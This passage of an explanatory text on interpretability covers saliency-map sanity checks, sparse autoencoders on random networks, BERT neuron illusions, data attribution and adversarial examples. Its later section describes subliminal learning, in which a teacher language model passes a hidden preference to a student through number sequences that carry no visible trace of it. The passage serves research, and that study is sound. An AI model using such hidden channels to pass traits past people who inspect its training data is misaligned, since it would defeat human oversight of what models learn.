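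The researchers took a version of Inception trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output back to the input. They redrew the maps after each step. For a photo of a junco, a small bird, the Guided Backpropagation map still looked the same after all the trained weights had been replaced.

With Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the bird's outline remained visible for several steps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately. The maps no longer showed which pixels raised the score and which lowered it, and someone looking only at each pixel's brightness would not have noticed.

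In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. Networks trained on these images memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels but could only guess on new images. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for these networks than for networks trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. Maps from a method that did this with medical scans and shuffled diagnoses could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

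### Why a map can look like an outline

An edge detector is a standard image-processing tool that finds sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained network, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a one-layer network that slides a small filter over the image, applies ReLU to each result and adds up the outputs.

The following invented example uses a single row of pixels and a filter with the random weights 2, 1 and −1. Each unit computes

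2 × (pixel to its left) + 1 × (its own pixel) − 1 × (pixel to its right)

and is active if the result is positive. The eight pixels come from the middle of a long row that is dark on the left and bright on the right.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit active? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

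A pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights that connect it to active units. Away from the edge, all the units are active, so the gradient is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 for both dark and bright pixels. It differs only beside the edge, where one unit is inactive. Other random weights would give different gradients, but the gradient could still vary only near the edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

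Methods that multiply by the input preserve the picture for a simpler reason. The black background of a handwritten digit has the value zero, so the product there is zero whatever the network has learned. A viewer who sees the digit in the map may conclude that the network recognised it.

Some later researchers use the weight test as a routine check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier and reports that they changed a great deal.

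### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have run the same test on internal features. A common way to find them is to use a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the activity at one point in the model from a small number of features. The transcoder that Anthropic used on Haiku is related, but it imitates a step of the model's computation.

Let x be the list of numbers that represents the activity. The autoencoder approximates it as

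x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as x, and each z is the strength of that feature at the moment. The autoencoder calculates the strengths from x, and most of them are zero. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where the first term measures the error and the second charges for active features.

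There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Suppose x has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The autoencoder can represent the activity (−3, −4) as 5 times the third feature, with the other two at zero. Two numbers can represent three features this way as long as few are active at once.

A large autoencoder has too many features for people to label, so researchers often have one language model read passages in which a feature is active and describe what the passages have in common. Another model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

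### Features in networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used each trained model and three random versions of it. One had the model's weights from before training, another had new random weights throughout, and the third had new random weights everywhere except where tokens enter and leave the model. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of tokens.

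The study scored 100 features from each autoencoder by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores for trained and random networks were close, and both were well above the control's. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of trained and random networks about equally well. In the largest model, the trained network's scores declined in later layers.

One feature came from the largest model with all its weights randomised. It was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the description might think the network had a concept of authority.

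A random network can have such a feature because it gives "Stark" the same list of random numbers wherever the token occurs. If the input activity is x = Dz, where z contains a few active causes and D their directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. Only the directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still find the causes. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make activity sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

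### What the critics replied

The first version of the study concluded that autoencoders may provide limited insight into what a model has learned. Critics in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, thought the scoring was mostly at fault. A feature that responds to a single token is the easiest kind to describe and predict, and random networks have many of them. One critic pointed to a feature that tracks a token's position in the text and argued that an autoencoder would not find it in a random network.

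The discussion also quotes a 2023 comparison by Anthropic that used a one-layer model. With random weights, the model had features for single tokens such as "span" and "file", but the researchers couldn't make much sense of its other features. They concluded that training gives the model's activity a richer structure than the text alone would.

Heap and colleagues had measured something similar. For each feature, they calculated the entropy

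H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the feature's activity that falls on each token. A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones.

Features in the noise control also had high entropy, meaning they were spread over many tokens, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. But in random networks, high-entropy features tended to have low interpretability scores. Only the trained network had features that were spread over many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

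The revised paper claims more narrowly that a high average score doesn't prove an autoencoder has found anything the model learned, and it allows that autoencoders may well find such things. The critics' replies support this narrower claim. They make a good case for particular features that nobody can find in a random network, but they don't show that a high average score proves anything was learned.

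### A neuron that seemed to stand for three things

An apparent finding can also come from the texts that researchers happen to use. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, a Google language model that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as the activity of a neuron in the last layer and looked for the sentences that activated that neuron most.

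Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meanings of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that began with dates and described historical events. In novels, some of the sentences it responded to most described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Anyone who used only one of these collections could have labelled the neuron confidently.

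The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random. Two people judged each set, and a set counted as having a pattern if both found one.

| How they chose the ten sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activity of a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Highest activity in a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| At random | 4 of 29 |

Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, produced patterns as often as real neurons did. The neurons examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text.

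BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. The resemblance changes with the collection because the four collections occupy different regions. In the same way, Italy's northernmost villages are Alpine and German-speaking, while Japan's northernmost towns include fishing ports. Each list has a pattern because neighbouring places resemble each other, but "north" doesn't mean "Alpine" or "fishing". The patterns reported also depended on who judged the sets, since some people were far readier to see patterns than others.

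Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted each collection by a neuron's activity, split it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs in each collection, compared with the 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce but a small fraction of the rate in any one collection.

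The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap described shows that different patterns don't prove a neuron has several unrelated functions. Still, someone who had studied that neuron only on religious texts would have mislabelled it.

### Input, dataset or network

The outline in a Guided Backpropagation map comes from the input, and the song titles come from the dataset used for the analysis. In both cases, the researchers wanted to learn about the network. They can separate the effects of the input, the dataset and the network by changing one and keeping the other two fixed.

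| What to change | What to keep | What it means if the finding stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | The input and the dataset | It doesn't depend on what the network learned |
| The dataset used for analysis | The network | It isn't peculiar to one collection of text |
| The input | The network and the method | It isn't peculiar to one case |

The finding should therefore disappear in the first comparison and hold in the second. Whether it should hold in the third depends on the claim, because an explanation of one photo should differ from an explanation of another.

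*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the first comparison into a statistical test. Its title alludes to a brain-imaging study that appeared to find activity in a dead salmon. Researchers choose a number T that measures how well an explanation fits, then apply the same method to B randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

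If 4 of 99 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. With only 19 random networks, p can't be lower than 0.05, so the test can take a lot of compute if each network needs its own autoencoder.

The result also depends on what the researchers randomise. In the Pythia study, the trained model's features look impressive compared with the noise control but ordinary compared with the random networks. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers would test what those layers add. A low p-value in any of these tests shows that the method found more than it would in that kind of random network, but the explanation could still be wrong.

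### Randomising the autoencoder

Apparent findings can also come from the autoencoder itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that autoencoders trained on the same part of a Llama model, with different random starting weights, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. A researcher who labels one autoencoder's features may therefore be describing a decomposition that another training run would not produce.

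Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features identified concepts such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72).

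"Close" is a loose description here, because a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started at right angles to a target could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Versions with completely fixed random directions are a stricter comparison. They identified concepts about as well as ordinary autoencoders in some settings, but were much worse at rebuilding the activity, explaining 58 per cent of its variance instead of 85. Training the directions therefore improves the autoencoder, although some of the usual scores barely change.

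The researchers present this as a criticism of the scores and say that a new autoencoder that clearly beat the random versions would deserve more confidence. Other researchers have begun making such comparisons. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies an autoencoder to a model of patients' disease histories, includes random directions among its baselines.

### Changing the activity

Interventions can provide stronger evidence than labels because they test whether a feature affects the output, but they also need baselines. Korznikov and colleagues copied feature values from Tokyo to try to make a language model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.72 on edits of this kind, and autoencoders with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The procedure learns which of tens of thousands of features to copy, so it can often find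 a useful combination even among random ones.

Researchers disagree about what such a successful search shows. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing a direction found this way can create an illusion, in which the change has the expected effect even though the model doesn't normally use that direction as the explanation implies. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the examples found in practice came from how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated the method.

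An intervention is more convincing if researchers can predict its result beforehand, as with the key frequencies in modular addition. Trying many edits and keeping the one that works provides weaker evidence, at least until that edit also works on new inputs.

### Tests with known answers

None of these comparisons shows whether an explanation is correct. To find that out, researchers need a case where they already know what the network uses.

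Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photos of places such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained two networks on these photos, one to name the object and one to name the place. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91 to 10 per cent, while the place network's rose from 94 to 95.5. A saliency map should therefore give the dog more importance for the object network than for the place network. Yang and Kim found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight things that mattered little, and that the ranking of methods depended on the measure.

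This shows only which network relies on the dog more. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) wanted to know exactly which part of a photo a network had to use. They took photos of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds were useless for predicting the labels. They then altered every photo that had been given one particular label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network could do better than guessing only by detecting the alteration.

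The researchers trained 100 networks this way, and 70 per cent of them were right on more than 95 per cent of test photos. The explanation methods should have assigned nearly all the importance to the region where the alteration appears, even in unaltered photos, because the alteration's absence is also a clue. No method did this consistently. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40 per cent of the photo, SHAP assigned it only 69 per cent of the importance on average, compared with the 40 per cent a random map would have assigned.

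Designing the data doesn't always determine what a network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a map that correctly ignored the centre would have been judged wrong if checked against the design of the data. Random labels, as in the bird photos, avoid this problem by leaving only one useful clue.

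Zhang and colleagues instead set a network's weights by hand. Their network identifies the most common colour among patches in an image. To detect one colour, it computes

C = ReLU(R + G + B − 2)

where R, G and B each equal 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value matches the target and 0 if it doesn't. C is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels, so every pixel in the patches matters equally. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave some of them positive scores and others negative scores, even when they were neighbours of similar colour.

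They also made the network behave unpredictably on unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. Deletion tests, like the one Colin and colleagues ran on their fox maps, were therefore unreliable. A hand-built network may differ from trained ones in other ways, so a method that works on it could still fail on them. But there is little reason to trust a method on a complicated network if it fails on one this simple.

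Korznikov and colleagues built a similar test for autoencoders. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. When all the features were equally common, one kind recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers have found in real models, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The best recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. The researchers had given every autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, but nobody knows these numbers for a real language model.

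## Explaining a model by the data it was trained on

Some researchers try to explain a trained network by describing how training produced it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They understand this code and can teach it to students, but the trained network also has millions of weights, and nobody they know feels able to grasp how those weights separate cats from dogs.

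Two games illustrate the difference. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁸ possible games, and nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. A few rules help a Go player, but a great many others would improve their game further.

Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is more like Go. People know, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a brain or a network has to store them. Most of the information in a working model therefore comes from the world, and it may not compress. People can, however, briefly state the architecture (how the units connect), the objective (what training tries to achieve), the learning rule (how the weights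 change) and where the data came from.

The training data are too large to state briefly. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that someone could read out every image and label to another person, but the listener still wouldn't understand the data as a whole.

### Compact descriptions found since

Researchers have since found compact descriptions of some networks, such as a sum of five cosines for a network that adds modulo 113. But the rule that network learned fits on one line, so its task is closer to tic-tac-toe than to Go. Ordinary addition also has a short rule, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a large collection of features to add, and a faithful graph of all the model's mechanisms would be overwhelmingly large.

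These results support Lillicrap and Kording's view of whole models, but partial descriptions have proved useful. In 2019 they wrote that the methods then available for studying trained networks were far from helping anyone improve a network's performance. Developers now use descriptions of internal activity to monitor models for misbehaviour. Lillicrap and Kording also allowed that researchers might one day find a compact language for describing trained networks. The demanding test they suggested for it is whether people can use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. So far, people have directly written only very simple networks, such as the one that counts coloured patches.

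Grace Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, agrees that short labels for neurons leave out most of what a network does, but expects more compact descriptions to exist. This is partly because some networks work equally well with a fraction of their weights, and partly because researchers in one study could predict as many as 95 per cent of a model's weights from the other 5 per cent. But a smaller set of numbers may be no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording mention image classifiers that other researchers had compressed to about 100,000 numbers, which still meant nothing to a person.

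Knowing the code and the data also leaves much about a model unexplained. Networks trained on the same sums can use different algorithms, and someone who has the code and a million photos would usually have to train the model to find out what it does. The husky classifier is an exception, because anyone who looked through its 20 training photos could have noticed the snow behind every wolf and guessed that the classifier would rely on it. With a million photos, they would need some way to find the ones that most affect what the model does.

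### Predicting the effect of removing an example

Data attribution methods score training examples, rather than input features, by how much each contributed to a model's behaviour. Researchers can check the scores by removing examples, retraining the model and seeing how its behaviour changes.

Suppose a model learns from the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and always predicts their mean, which is 10. If we remove 30 and train again, the prediction falls to 5. Retraining is easy here but takes a lot of computation for a large model, so researchers try to predict the result instead.

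One way is to give every example a weight that says how much it counts in training. (These weights belong to the examples and are separate from the weights inside the model.) The prediction is then

f(w) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

An influence function measures how quickly the prediction changes when an example's weight changes slightly from 1. For the number 30, this slope is (30 − 10)/5 = 4. Removing 30 lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so we would expect the prediction to fall by 4, to 6. The real answer is 5, because the slope gets steeper as the weight falls. In general, the estimate is

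f̂(w) = f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ) · (wᵢ − 1)

where f(1) is the prediction when every example has a weight of 1.

| Numbers removed | Estimated prediction | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6 | 12 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 and 30 | 6.4 | 4 |

The estimate is least accurate when two numbers are removed together, because it adds their separate effects. It becomes more accurate as the dataset grows. For the mean of 50,000 numbers, the slope would predict 99.998 per cent of the change from removing any one of them.

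An influence function is one way to build a datamodel, a function that predicts how a model would behave if it had been trained on different data. Another way is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear equation to the results, much as LIME fits one to copies of a photo with patches missing. This takes a lot of computation, since every subset needs its own training run.

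The slope has a simple formula for a mean or a linear regression. In a deep network, an example affects the weights through thousands of training steps, and earlier methods only approximated the slope. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate it exactly by working back through every step. To test this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, they repeatedly removed a random 1 per cent of the training photos and retrained. Their predictions of the retrained network's loss on test photos had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the real losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model trained further on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

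This works only if training responds smoothly to the data, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, so researchers have to modify them first.

Randomness in training causes another difficulty. Two models trained on the same data can behave differently, and no method can predict that difference from the data. For a prediction f̂ and a real output f,

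average squared error = (f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f

and only the first term depends on the method. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second by fixing the network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the examples. They can then ask how one particular model would have behaved with different data. A refused loan applicant would need an answer of this kind.

Even an exact score doesn't show why an example matters or whether the model should have learned from it. The number 30 raises the prediction from 5 to 10, but it could be a real observation or a 3.0 with the decimal point missing. Removing random examples also tests only fairly small changes to the training data. Testing what the husky classifier would do without snowy wolves would mean removing all its wolves, which changes training much more than removing a random 1 per cent of examples.

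### Images that look mislabelled

Training data can also explain behaviour that looks like a malfunction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such alterations work because classifiers rely on real patterns in the data that people can't see.

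They distinguish features by whether they survive an attack. Let y be 1 for photos of dogs and −1 for photos of cats, and let f(x) measure some pattern in photo x. The pattern is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if this still holds after the most damaging alteration δ that the attacker may make:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a faint pattern measures 0.05 in every dog photo and −0.05 in every cat photo. A classifier could separate the two perfectly with this pattern alone. But an attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.1 can make the classifier label any dog photo a cat, although a person would see no difference.

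To test whether real photos contain such patterns, the researchers altered each training photo slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in a different class, then labeled it with that class. A photo that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "frog". They trained new classifiers on only these photos and tested them on unaltered ones. They chose the new labels at random in one version and gave each class a fixed replacement in another, so that, for example, every dog photo was labeled "frog".

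| Training photos | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed labels is the most informative, because a classifier that had learned from the visible shapes would label dogs in normal photos as frogs and get nearly everything wrong. The new classifiers must have learned something else that identifies dogs in normal photos. This would also explain why an alteration that fools one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same invisible patterns.

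### Whether the patterns are in the data

Several researchers proposed other explanations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the altered photos with random labels also contained faint traces of robust features. These traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy, but not for the result with fixed labels, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

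Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify photos from wrongly labelled examples even when the photos are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, had it label all 50,000 training photos, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these photos with their wrong labels correctly classified 49.7 per cent of normal test photos. In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled 8. A new network trained on the clothes with these labels recognised 91 per cent of real digits. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them.

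Ilyas and colleagues replied that this supports their account. A moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that mistake would learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. Their own experiments also worked when the new network had a different architecture, so it could not just have been recovering the first network's weights. Both explanations can be true, because the first network learned its associations from correctly labelled photos and the new network then learned them from the first network's mistakes.

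But some adversarial examples don't contain useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same photos. These alterations fooled another network only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with these alterations, the new network learned to call dogs frogs and was right on only 2.5 per cent of normal photos. This counts against the idea that any photos labelled by a network will pass on what it learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist, and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns.

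Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the main experiments and measured how common each kind is. They trained four more networks from different random weights and checked whether an attack on one network also changed the outputs of the others. Many of the weakest successful attacks exploited quirks of one network, while most stronger ones changed patterns that all the networks used. Flipping, cropping or rotating the altered photo restored the network's original classification 86 per cent of the time when the attack fooled only that network, but less than 5 per cent of the time for ordinary attacks.

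How useful an invisible pattern is also depends on what the model is trained to do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made photos that contained only the patterns an ordinary classifier used. On one dataset, a classifier trained on these photos with labels kept 64.5 per cent of the accuracy it would have had with normal photos. A network that learned without labels, by matching different versions of the same photo, kept only 7.4 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts for one kind of training. The photos alone therefore don't determine whether a network will use the patterns in them.

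Other researchers explain adversarial examples by what happens inside the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute them to superposition, which occurs when a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. If an attacker raises 50 features by 0.1 each, and each passes on a tenth of that increase to a target feature, the target rises by 0.5. In very small networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks more effective, and that training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly.

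Explaining adversarial attacks by how features overlap inside a model is compatible with explaining them by the training data. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that correlations in the data determine how features overlap, and that the overlap determines which attacks work. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer to overlap. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the division between kept and dropped features may be much less clear in real data.

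### A preference passed on through numbers

Nobody could have found the invisible patterns by looking at the photos, but the patterns did at least help to identify what the photos showed. Language models can also learn traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model (the teacher) to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model (the student) on the numbers, without the instruction, and the student came to prefer owls too. They called this subliminal learning.

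The effect can be large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports an experiment on a preference for cats in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. The original model chose cats in 3.1 per cent of its answers. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose them in 2.9 per cent, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats chose them in 91.1 per cent. Researchers keep only the numbers and separators in such data, so a person who read all of it would find nothing about cats.

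The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. Let θ₀ be the weights of the original model and θ₀ + εΔ those of the teacher, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is how far the teacher has moved. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

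‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

This is negative if δ points even partly in the teacher's direction and is small enough. Suppose there are only two weights, the teacher has moved from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and training on the numbers moves the student to (0.1, 0.3). Most of that movement is in another direction, but the student's squared distance from the teacher still falls from 1 to 0.9. If the teacher's change in weights gave it its preference for owls, the student also becomes slightly more likely to prefer them. There is no particular reason to expect a model that started with different weights to move that way, and the movement might affect it differently.

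Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the preference in the models' internal activity. The instruction shifts the teacher's activity in a particular direction, they found, and training on the numbers shifts the student's in a similar one. Undoing this shift in the student removed more than half of the preference. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost no preference. They could also predict some cases in which students wouldn't acquire a preference. In Qwen, adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't make the model prefer those animals, and students didn't acquire those preferences either. Directions from another model, OLMo, didn't help predict Qwen's numbers, which fits the early experiments, where preferences didn't pass between different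 models.

But a shared starting point turned out not to be strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia models, varying how much the two models in a pair had in common. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
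|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the training text, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the target animal. Even with neither in common, far more students beat every control than we would expect by chance, although the effect was usually tiny. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo models.

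Researchers also disagree about how easily subliminal learning happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers often train instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it with all the weights trained, but in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the preference often appeared only under the instructions the student had seen in training. One student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with Qwen's standard instructions but in 12.9 per cent without them, against an original rate of 8.9 per cent. Someone who tested only without the instructions could easily miss the preference.

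A person could measure some of the information in the numbers. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. Students trained on these random numbers still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Earlier experiments with other models had found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes this to the teacher behaving much like a random network when it writes numbers, so the signal has no meaning to preserve. In either case, a person couldn't find a preference for owls in a table of frequencies without knowing how the student would respond to it.

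Data attribution could take the student into account, since a method like MAGIC follows training from the student's own initial weights. Such a method might identify the sequences that contributed most to the student's preference for owls. But a person reading those sequences would see only numbers, and would have to study the student to find out why they had this effect.

### A theory of training

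The same data can affect two models differently, so explaining a model by its data requires an account of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such an account is beginning to emerge. They call it "learning mechanics" because training moves a model's weights much as forces move an object. It would start from the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule, the same things Lillicrap and Kording thought people could state.

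One source of support is that researchers can solve some simple cases exactly. The model that predicts a mean is such a case. Suppose it starts with the prediction θ₀, and each training step moves it a fixed fraction η of the way towards 10. After t steps the prediction is

θₜ = 10 + (θ₀ − 10)(1 − η)ᵗ

If it starts at 0 and η is one half, it goes to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. We can calculate where it will be after 50 steps without running them, and see that the starting point soon stops mattering. In a deep network, the starting point can keep mattering, as subliminal learning shows, and the equations are far harder to solve. Simon and colleagues point to progress on simplified networks, including deep networks without the nonlinear steps between layers.

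They cite four other kinds of evidence. Some networks become easier to analyse when they are infinitely wide or deep. Simple laws describe how performance improves with more data and computing. Researchers are getting better at separating the effects of settings such as the learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) from the rest of training. Different networks also often develop similar internal representations, which suggests that a general theory could explain them.

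The theory would mostly predict overall quantities, just as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that this comparison would work for brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. But they were arguing against a compact description of what a brain or network has learned. Simon and colleagues want a compact description of how networks learn, and say the theory should not try to describe everything.

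A developer with such a theory might predict how much a model would gain from more data, or choose a learning rate without trial and error. The theory probably wouldn't explain why the model called one particular husky a wolf. Simon and colleagues compare their field to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to work alongside each other. They acknowledge that people still discover most training methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. Their title is therefore a forecast, and although existing results support it, nobody has yet combined them into one theory.

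The data may be the hardest part to include in an explanation. Researchers can record every weight and every step of training, but Simon and colleagues note that nobody has found a simple description of real datasets. Lindsay asks whether an account of vision must always include all of ImageNet, or whether a set of statistics could replace it. Lindsay is encouraged that image-generating models seem able to condense much of what natural images have in common. But those models are also large trained networks, so researchers would have to explain them too.

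## Learning about the world from an opaque model: disease, orbits and chess

Scientists often train a network because they want to understand something else, such as a disease. For example, in 2016 Riccardo Miotto and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York described Deep Patient, a network they had trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 patients. Deep Patient turns a patient's records into a more abstract list of numbers, which doctors could use to predict diseases or find similar patients.

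The researchers tested Deep Patient's predictions for 78 medical problems, including severe diabetes, certain cancers and schizophrenia. The test set was 76,214 patients, each with at least ten records from 1980 to 2013 and a new diagnosis in 2014. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* reports that Deep Patient improved predictive accuracy by 15 per cent. Doctors find schizophrenia hard to predict, so they might hope to learn about it from a model that predicts it well. But Joel Dudley, one of the developers, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

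### Why opacity might not matter

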